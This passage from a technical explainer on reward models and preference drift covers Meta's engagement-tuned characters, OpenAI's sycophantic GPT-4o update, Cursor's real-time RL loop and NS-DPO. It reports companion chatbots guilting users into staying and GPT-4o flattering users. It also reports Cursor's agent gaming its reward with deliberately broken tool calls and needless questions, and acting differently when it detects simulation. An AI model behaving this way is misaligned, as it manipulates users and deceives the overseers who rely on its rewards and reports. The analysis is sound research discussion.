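| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September model judged 72.5% of static comparisons correctly in its own batch and 57.2% in the October batch. Its accuracy on interactive comparisons fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. The October model scored 72.1% on static comparisons and 64.4% on interactive ones in the October batch, so the September model's drop wasn't simply due to harder comparisons.

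A reward model a month out of date had lost most of its advantage over guessing. Retraining restored almost all of the lost accuracy and did little harm to accuracy on older comparisons. The largest drop on an old batch from one model to the next was 2 points, and the December reward model did better on September's comparisons than the September model had. These results are strong evidence for continuing to retrain.

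It is less clear that the reward model was ageing. If it were slowly going out of date, it should have done worse each month, but the September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three batches, so the whole loss came at the first one. A month of newer data didn't help on November's comparisons either, where the September and October models were practically level. It did help on December's, where the November model beat the October one by 6 points. Much of the loss may therefore come from what the comparisons in a batch have in common, such as their topics, their characters or the people who judged them, rather than from the passage of time.

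### Why this isn't preference drift

A fall in accuracy from one month to the next could be caused by changing preferences or by distribution shift, which would lower accuracy even if every annotator's taste stayed the same. The responses changed over this period as Meta released V10 between the September and October batches, V11 between October and November, and V12 between November and December. The prompts changed too, since users were now replying to a different model and some were asking it for pictures.

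The annotators' instructions, meanwhile, stayed nearly constant. Meta deliberately kept the guidelines steady so that labels from different months would be compatible, and adjusted them only when changes to the product required it. (The change about emoji after V12 is one exception, and it may have affected the December batch.)

The accuracy of Meta's reward models on old batches did not fall sharply after retraining, so a large reversal of taste on familiar responses is unlikely. The kettle example shows the drop that such a reversal would cause. A reward model trained on January's data ranks the emoji list above the paragraph, which is right 73% of the time in January. After retraining on equal amounts of January and June data, it ranks the paragraph higher, which is right 88% of the time in June but only 27% of the time in January.

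A smaller or narrower change could still have gone unnoticed. If December's responses look different enough from September's, a reward model can learn separate standards for each and fit both batches well. Label noise would also hide a modest change. In another experiment, Meta had three people judge each pair. Measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, training improved the reward models' accuracy by at most 2.4 points, compared with 4 to 6 points on pairs where all three agreed. Ordinary labels hid most of the improvement and could easily hide a small drift in preferences. To look for such a drift, Meta would need several annotators to relabel September's pairs in December.

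### Why Meta trained on annotators' choices

With millions of users, Meta could have trained directly on their reactions. Its user-signal models mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better, but the team decided against using them as the reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users tend to ignore a clarifying question and reward the final answer, so a model of thumbs-ups learns to prefer long answers to questions.
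- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and good night. The model then learns to reward flattery, a problem OpenAI also met with ChatGPT.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as generating images. A model can predict reactions by recognising the activity without judging the response.
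- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

Meta instead uses these models as extra scores when it chooses among candidate responses in rejection sampling. A flawed score can then only affect which response Meta chooses from a few that the language model would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning would push the language model toward responses that exploit the flaw.

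The process still selects for engagement. Annotators mainly judge which response is more engaging, and A/B tests determine which versions and training methods are kept. Choosing among fifteen versions optimizes the engagement measure far less strongly than thousands of training updates would, but over the years the choices consistently favor more engaging models.

### Does engagement measure what people want?

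Engagement has advantages as a measure. It comes from the people who use the characters, it takes their time, and random assignment shows that the new version caused the difference. It also changes as users' preferences change. If users grow tired of emoji, a version that uses many emoji will lose the A/B test even if the annotators' guidelines still favour it. V12 scored well on a reward model trained on annotators' choices but did worse with users, and without the A/B test Meta might have counted it as a success.

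But people also send messages for reasons other than enjoying the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps, none of them Meta's. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37% of cases, for example by making the user feel guilty. The sixth, built for wellness, never did. The team also tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after the chatbot said an ordinary goodbye, and 3.60 after it hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity explained this difference, and anger explained some of the extra messages after more controlling replies. Enjoyment explained none of the extra messages. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

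Each of those messages would count towards engagement depth. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a long enough test might penalise the tactics, but seven days may be too short.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They took the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same model that Meta's characters start from, and adjusted its internal activity to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking, or more distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and each person talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the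 twentieth, the difference had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the distant ones had risen. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed throughout.

Attachment went the other way. People felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting more of it, and 23% of the participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Breadth and depth count how often people come back and how much they write, which is closer to wanting than to liking. (The participants had to talk to the model every weekday, so the study doesn't show how much they would have used it by choice.)

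It is harder to say whether heavy use harms people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. In surveys, people who use chatbots more heavily or more personally often report feeling worse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower well-being among users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, who sought companionship and disclosed more about themselves. This may be because unhappy people are more likely to look for company in an app.

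Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, partly dealt with this by surveying Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and adjusting for their initial well-being. People who had used the chatbots intensively were more likely to still be using them at the second survey. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because those users spent less time with others in person. The indirect effect was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. Something else could have both reduced their contact with people and increased their chatbot use.

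Randomised experiments disagree about whether chatbots affect users' wellbeing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who chatted with a companion for at least ten minutes on most days over three weeks were no lonelier than people who played word games. Kirk and colleagues found that the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. But in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result doesn't carry over directly to social characters. The experiments don't establish that Meta's gains in engagement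 made users worse off, and they give no reason to think the gains made users better off.

Safety checks look for harmful responses, so they don't settle the matter. *Position* (2026), which calls for training language models for long-term well-being, notes that a model can be safe and broadly aligned and still be optimised for short-term engagement. In September 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered companies including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and what they do to protect children. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until an updated version was ready, according to the Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026).

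A developer could measure liking directly by running some A/B tests for longer and asking users at the end what they think of the character. A longer test might give a different result, because in Kirk and colleagues' data the advantage of the relationship-seeking versions shrank by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate, it would still be 9.6 points after a week of weekday conversations, when a seven-day test would end, but would disappear after a little over six weeks. Meta's users often already knew the characters, so novelty may have mattered less to them. But a version that won its test on warmth alone could have lost its appeal by the time the next one was ready.

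## Rewards from users' reactions: OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update and Cursor's coding agent

Meta kept its models of users' reactions out of reinforcement learning. OpenAI added such reactions to ChatGPT's reward in an April 2025 update, which it began withdrawing four days after the release started. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a training loop that uses programmers' reactions to produce a new version of its model about every five hours.

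Like engagement, reactions are free, come from the people who use the model, and change when their preferences do. But people can only react to what they notice, and much of what matters about an answer shows up later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each combined many small changes that the company had tested separately, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored responses on several criteria, such as whether they were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them, and the weight of each score affected what the model learned.

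The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and brought in fresher data. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

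OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The company didn't publish a test that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs reward probably contributed but hasn't been shown to be the only cause.

It may seem odd that several good changes could add up to a bad one, but the formula for the best policy allows it. Suppose a model can answer with honest criticism or with flattery, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. The total reward puts the honest answer ahead by 1, and β is 0.25. Now suppose that each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4:

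| Changes made | Honest answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 31% |
| All three | −0.2 | 69% |

A tester who tried each change separately would see flattery rise from 2% to 8% and might well accept that in return for some other improvement. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

### What the tests before release showed

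The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were concerned more with its changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

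The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward also used those ratings. A policy trained to get more thumbs-ups should get more of them, whether or not its answers are better. Meta's A/B test revealed V12's failure because it measured something that the reinforcement learning had not directly trained for.

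OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

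### Why approval can reward flattery

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of giving better responses. A reward model makes this easy because it predicts which response people will choose, and the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't include their reasons. If people pick answers because they agree with them, the reward model learns to reward agreement. It is also easier for people to see whether an answer agrees with them than to check whether it is right.

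Ordinary comparisons have the same problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had published from its 2022 project. Responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem wouldn't show up in usage figures either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet participants rated those answers as better and were more willing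 to use the model again, so an A/B test that counted ratings or return visits would have favoured the sycophantic model.

Another weakness of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is that few people give them. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, often those with extreme opinions. If some groups click more often than others, the ratings can favor the response that fewer people valued. Suppose that 10,000 people receive honest criticism of a business plan. It helps 7,000 of them, and 1% of those click thumbs-up. It annoys the other 3,000, and 3% of those click thumbs-down. The result is 70 thumbs up and 90 down, or 44% approval. Another 10,000 people receive praise, which pleases 6,000 and leaves 4,000 unimpressed. If 3% of the pleased click thumbs-up and 1% of the unimpressed click thumbs-down, the result is 180 up and 40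 down, or 82% approval. The praise gets almost twice the approval rate of the criticism, although 1,000 fewer people valued it.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's model, Composer, works as an agent: a programmer describes a task, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor's researchers describe training it on real use. They had first tried the method on Tab, the company's autocomplete model. A cycle goes as follows:

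1. Programmers work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Software turns the programmers' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The team runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark of coding tasks, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users who let the editor choose their model.

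Most of Composer's reinforcement learning still takes place in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer's behaviour is much harder to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about the later Composer 2, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the model sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

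The cycle is fast enough that the data is on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that it comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would raise the risk of overoptimisation. Even on-policy data gives a noisy signal. In a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but the model attempts a real user's task only once. GRPO can't learn from a single attempt, because the group's average equals its only reward and the advantage is always zero. Cursor must judge each attempt against some other baseline and average over large batches.

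Fast cycles also waste computing power because, according to Cassano, processors sit idle for long stretches while the system waits for data from the current version. The method can't build a model from scratch, since nobody would use a bad model long enough to provide feedback.

Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest, and Cursor gives neither the underlying rates nor a margin of error. Detecting gains this small takes many sessions. If 20% of sessions led to a complaint and the new version cut that share by 3.13%, to 19.4%, a standard test would need about 63,000 sessions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single five-hour cycle may therefore be too short to show whether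 the last update helped.

Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a learned reward model or a set of fixed rules turns reactions into rewards. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked about the reward, Cassano would say only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the result. The difference matters for this kind of training because a rule such as "one point if the edit is still there" can't lose accuracy on new responses the way a reward model does. A rule can still reward the wrong thing, and Cursor found two ways its own reward did.

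### Broken tool calls and needless questions

The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands through which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward for failing them.

This can happen even though nothing rewards the broken call directly. If success earns 1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. A discarded example leaves the policy unchanged, which in the simplest form of reinforcement learning is the same as a reward of 0. As training makes failed attempts less likely, probability shifts to the broken call, the one option that training never penalizes. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also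 earns −1, an honest attempt again has the higher expected reward.

The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Programmers often want such questions when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't penalize them all. But the reward never discouraged further questions, however many Composer asked, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

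Both exploits could occur even if users' preferences stayed the same, because the errors were in the rules for turning behaviour into reward. More data of the same kind wouldn't have corrected either exploit, and each new training cycle would have reinforced them, up to five times a day.

### Do real users expose a bad reward?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

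That last claim is true, but it assumes what the developer needs to find out. Composer's exploits raised the reward, or at least kept it from falling, because the reward did not capture what users wanted. In the one case where Cursor explains how it found the exploit, the team was monitoring the rate of edits separately from the reward. Frustrated users may have contributed to the discovery, but someone still had to notice the pattern and decide that it was bad.

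The OpenAI update is a harder case for the argument. Many users liked the flattering model when they tried it, so their reactions hid the fault, and both the thumbs reward and the A/B test failed to detect it. OpenAI noticed the problem within days of the full release, with the help of user feedback, so a larger group of users eventually provided something like a bug report.

Users are more likely to catch errors in code than in personal advice. A program that crashes will annoy the user however politely the agent described it, and users have usually done at least some checking of the edits they keep. Someone who gets bad advice about a quarrel may not find out for months that it was bad, and may never connect the outcome with the advice. Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where users soon run into the agent's mistakes.

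Even in coding, users' reactions are an imperfect measure of quality. An edit can stay in the codebase because it works or because nobody has read it, so an agent might score well on persistence by writing long, plausible changes that users don't bother to check. Dissatisfied follow-ups also fall when users give up and go elsewhere, which a count of complaints would register as an improvement. The breadth measure in Meta's A/B tests would detect those departures.

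### Learning from what users say next

A follow-up message contains more information than a thumbs-down. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), by Jin, Xu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, studied over a million ChatGPT conversations from the public dataset WildChat. It used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. 26.5% retried a request with feedback, 4.8% retried one without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

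Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two versions. In the first, a model rewrites the reply that drew the complaint, taking the complaint into account, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, which also works for requests with no follow-up, the model writes 64 responses and a reward model picks the best and worst for that user. Both versions use a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations.

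The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and had OpenAI's o3 model compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones, judging as the user might. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with the first version and to 51.3% with the second. Ten human judges, each looking at 50 replies, preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time.

These gains depended heavily on filtering. A reward model discarded rewrites that scored below the original, and a further check removed low-quality examples. Without filtering, the first version improved by only 2.5 points on the tests with users' conversations, compared with 23.4 points with it. Users' feedback included harmful requests and demands that contradicted their earlier ones. Much like OpenAI's primary reward signal, the filter let the developer learn from users without accepting everything they said.

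The content of users' complaints accounted for only part of the gain. When the model rewrote its replies from scratch without seeing the complaint, the win rate still rose to 46.3%, an increase equal to about 70% of the full gain.

*DRIFT* supports the same conclusion. It uses about 89,000 WildChat conversations, of which 12% contained a reply that displeased the user and 5% one that pleased them. In each round, DPO trains the policy on pairs in which the displeasing reply is the loser and a fresh response from the current policy is the winner. The policy is normally given the user's complaint and an instruction to improve before it writes the winner, but leaving both out made little difference. Complaints seem to be most useful for showing where a model failed, and a capable model can often work out a better answer by itself.

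With a 7-billion-parameter model, *DRIFT* raised the score on a benchmark of difficult user requests from 48.7 to 52.5 over four rounds, but the score slipped to 51.2 in the fifth. An older method reversed this approach, keeping the pleasing replies as fixed winners and using the policy's own responses as losers. Its score fell to 42.9 after one round and 37.9 after two. Fixed examples of bad answers stay useful for longer than fixed examples of good ones, which hold the policy back once it can do better. The remedy for self-rewarding models relied on the same asymmetry when it used the original model to supply the losers.

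Neither method removes the bias toward agreement. A user told they are wrong may well complain, and an answer rewritten to address the complaint could simply agree with them. *DRIFT* also gets its labels from GPT-4, using criteria that GPT-4 derived from conversations with thumbs ratings, so any bias in who clicks the buttons can carry over into the labels. Wang and colleagues checked that training did not make the model more toxic or easier to talk into harmful answers, but those checks don't measure flattery.

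Neither experiment followed people whose preferences were changing. *DRIFT* used the same logs in every round. Jin and colleagues also trained on fixed logs. They replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones that Llama reconstructed, so some users' complaints were about text that the trained model had never written. They expect a live loop to bring major gains, but didn't test one.

Personas may be the more promising part for keeping up with changing preferences. In a sample of 5,000 users, 36% preferred concise responses and 50% preferred expansive ones, so a single reward would disappoint many users. A developer can also update a persona from a user's latest conversations without retraining the policy. Giving the model the persona when it answered raised the first version's win rate on personalisation from 54.6% to 62.5%, though its score for following instructions fell by a point. If a user grew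 tired of emoji lists, a note in their persona could stop the lists the same day, but a persona could also record that the user dislikes being contradicted.

### Fast updates and slow feedback

Cursor's loop trains almost entirely on reactions to the current version, so old judgements can't outweigh newer ones when tastes change, whereas they could in Anthropic's and Meta's pooled data. If programmers grew tired of long explanations, their reactions would show it and new versions could adapt within the week, provided that the policy still wrote some short ones.

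However, the loop would react the same way to any other change in the feedback. Feedback collected over five hours comes from whoever is at work then, so a version trained on feedback from a European morning may learn from different habits than one trained on feedback from a Californian afternoon. The rewards alone can't show whether users have changed their minds or different users are responding.

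A more basic limit is that people can take a long time to learn whether an edit was good. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, which is enough time to learn that an agent asks too many questions, responds slowly or makes changes that programmers immediately undo. If someone discovers two weeks later that an edit caused a security problem, Cursor could have produced 67 newer versions of the agent by then. The discovery is probably the most important feedback on that edit, but it concerns a policy that Cursor replaced long ago. To use it, Cursor would have to train on off-policy data, which the five-hour cycle is meant to avoid. Weighting the old data would hardly help, because an agent's session can run to many thousands of tokens, which would make the weights extreme.

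The same conflict arises when tasks take longer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cassano says Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out stable settings, but will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer.

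Longer sessions also make it harder to tell which step deserved the reward, because a single error among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor later addressed this in training Composer 2.5, without waiting for users' reactions. It inserted a written hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model had made a mistake. The hint led the model to a better choice, and Cursor trained the model to move toward that choice without the hint, for that turn only.

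Cursor's newer models also rely on user data, but apparently in a different way. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens that include programmers' interactions with agents, followed by reinforcement learning on constructed problems. *Introducing Grok 4.7*, about the model two releases later, reports a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted toward problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions real-time RL. At the end of November 2026, Cursor became Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), and it kept the software that connects the model to the user's code. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the five-hour loop continues.

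To find out whether users later have regrets, a developer has to ask them. For code, the developer could check edits again after a month and ask programmers whether they would accept them now. For a chatbot, the developer could wait a few weeks and then ask a random sample of users, including people who never click a button, whether the advice turned out well. These answers would be too late and too few to drive an update every five hours, but a developer could use them to check whether the quick signals match users' later judgments and to see when the reward needs to change.

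## Giving recent judgements more weight than old ones

Old comparisons mislead a reward model once people have changed their minds, but discarding them loses judgements that still hold. A compromise is to keep the old comparisons but give each one less weight as it ages. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for language models in a method called Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimisation (NS-DPO).

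### A reward with a date

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives a response one score for all time. Son and colleagues use a version in which the score also depends on the time t of the judgement:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \text{ at time } t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

In the kettle example, the emoji list's score is 2 in January and −1 in June. The developer wants the scores at the present time T but only has comparisons from steps 1 to T−1. NS-DPO fits the present scores to all of them and multiplies the loss for each comparison by a weight that depends on its age:

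$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{\text{won}},T) - r(x_i,y_{\text{lost}},T)\big)$$

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest step have weight 1, those from the step before have weight γ, those from the step before that have weight γ², and so on. Setting γ = 1 gives the usual loss.

In this form, the loss trains an explicit reward model, which a developer could use with PPO or rejection sampling in any of the loops described so far. To get NS-DPO, replace each score with β log(π/π_ref), as in ordinary DPO. Z cancels as before:

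$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{won}}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{won}}|x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{lost}}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{lost}}|x_i)}\right)$$

The method needs only one extra piece of information, the date of each comparison. The weight of older comparisons can shrink with each day, week or round. In the earlier example with four equal batches, people turned against emoji lists just before the fourth batch, but the list still scored 0.3 higher than the paragraph with all four batches weighted equally. If the weight halves with each round, the newest batch carries 53% of the total, and the list scores 0.4 lower than the paragraph.

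### What the discount costs

Suppose that a developer collects 100 comparisons at each of 100 time steps, and that people turn against emoji lists at step 81. The new preferences make up 20% of the data. With γ = 0.95, their share of the weight is

$$\frac{1-0.95^{20}}{1-0.95^{100}} = \frac{0.642}{0.994} \approx 65\%$$

The table shows results for other discounts. The third column gives the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², calculated as in the last example of weighting. The last column gives the emoji list's fitted score minus the paragraph's, which should now be −2.

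| γ | Weight on steps 81 to 100 | Effective number of comparisons | Emoji list minus paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10,000 | +0.44 |
| 0.99 | 29% | 9,236 | +0.22 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 3,854 | −0.68 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 1,900 | −1.43 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 900 | −1.93 |

With γ = 0.95, the reward model gets the order right but underestimates how much people now dislike the list. A smaller γ brings the score closer to the truth on average, but leaves less data for learning everything else. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of comparisons, so at γ = 0.8 it is 3.3 times as large as with no discount. If Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons applied here, γ = 0.9 would leave slightly too few.

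Collecting for longer doesn't help much either. With γ = 0.95, the effective number of comparisons can't exceed 39 steps' worth, however long the record. To get more, the developer has to collect more comparisons per step.

If preferences haven't changed, discounting old judgements wastes data, though the loss may be small in practice. According to the √(log M) law of Aouad and colleagues, going from 10,000 comparisons to 3,854 would lower the best achievable gain by only about 5%. Son and colleagues found that NS-DPO did as well as DPO on a dataset without drift.

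### The variation budget

The theory behind NS-DPO doesn't assume that preferences change in any particular way. It only limits the total amount of change. Write θ*_t for the parameters of the best policy at time t. Son and colleagues assume that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\|\theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t\big\| \;\le\; B_T$$

and call B_T the variation budget. A budget of 3 allows one jump of 3 or a hundred moves of 0.03. If people change their minds and then change back, both moves count, even though they end where they began.

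The analysis splits the error in the fitted parameters into two parts. **Learning error** comes from having a limited number of noisy judgements, and it would exist without any drift. **Tracking error** comes from fitting today's reward to judgements that people made when they wanted something else. Lowering γ reduces tracking error but makes the fit depend on fewer comparisons. To balance them, Son and colleagues set

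$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}}$$

where d is the number of parameters. More drift calls for a smaller γ, and a longer record for one closer to 1. In their simplest simulation, eight parameters moved a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps, for which the formula gives 0.94. The exact value hardly mattered, since accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97.

They then bound the regret, which is how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best policy would. With n comparisons spread over the period, the bound is of order

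$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4}$$

compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods when the reward is fixed. Halving the regret therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. (Drift isn't the only possible reason for the slower rate. An earlier analysis of DPO with random labelling errors also arrived at n^(−1/4).)

The bound can't hold for every kind of drift that the budget allows. If people change their minds just after the last comparison, no number of earlier comparisons will reveal it. One inequality in the proof holds when the change is spread evenly over the period but fails when it all comes at the end. The rate is better read as a result about gradual drift or changes that happened a while ago.

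The formula for γ also requires the developer to know B_T. Bandit theory, which studies programs that repeatedly choose an action and observe its reward, has methods that avoid this kind of requirement. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) describes a framework from 2021 that gets close to the best possible regret without knowing in advance how much the rewards will drift. However, NS-DPO learns from a fixed dataset, while a bandit keeps receiving new rewards.

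Repeated RLHF also collects new data, but theory for it usually assumes fixed preferences. For example, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an algorithm that refits the reward model to all comparisons collected so far, and its total regret over T rounds grows only like √T. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) suggests that handling drifting feedback may improve alignment methods, and Son and colleagues leave the online version of NS-DPO to future work.

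### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on three datasets in which they controlled how preferences changed.

The first used survey questions about global issues and the answers people gave in different countries. The comparisons followed American opinion for the first third of the 100 time steps, shifted gradually over the middle third, and followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third. The team kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. NS-DPO predicted the final country's preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference to ordinary DPO's results.

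In the second dataset, one public reward model labelled the comparisons before a sudden switch at step 51, 66 or 81, and a different one labelled those after it. The team also varied how often the two models disagreed, from 50% of comparisons to all of them. NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally when the models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer. When they disagreed on more and the switch came late, the gap between the methods reached 20 points, far more than the margin of error of about 4 points for a test set of 500 comparisons.

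In the extreme case, if every preference reverses at step 81, then 80% of DPO's training labels are wrong, so it learns the wrong order. NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 puts 65% of the weight on correct labels. At that discount, the new preferences outweigh the old ones 14 steps after a reversal.

The third dataset used Anthropic's harmlessness conversations from 2022 and switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. NS-DPO again did better, by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. But for the sudden switches, the team chose γ with a formula that includes the date of the switch. For a switch at step 81, the formula gives γ = 0.76, which puts over 99% of the weight on the new preferences and makes 15,000 comparisons count as about 1,090. A real developer wouldn't know the date, so the results for sudden switches probably make NS-DPO look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

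Nobody's preferences actually changed in any of these experiments. Each experiment also uses a single training run on a fixed dataset, with no new responses from the policy, so it leaves out most of what goes wrong in repeated rounds. The experiments measure accuracy on comparisons, which is how often training raised the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the loser's. A policy can rank two responses correctly and still rarely write either of them. The experiments are good evidence that discounting older judgements recovers a changed preference from time-stamped comparisons, but whether people would like the resulting responses better is still untested.

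### Windows, restarts and change detection

A simpler option is a sliding window, which keeps the newest comparisons at full weight and drops the rest. In the example, a window of 20 steps is ideal because it puts all the weight on the new preferences and has an effective number of 2,000 comparisons. A discount of 0.9 has nearly the same effective number but leaves 12% of the weight on old preferences.

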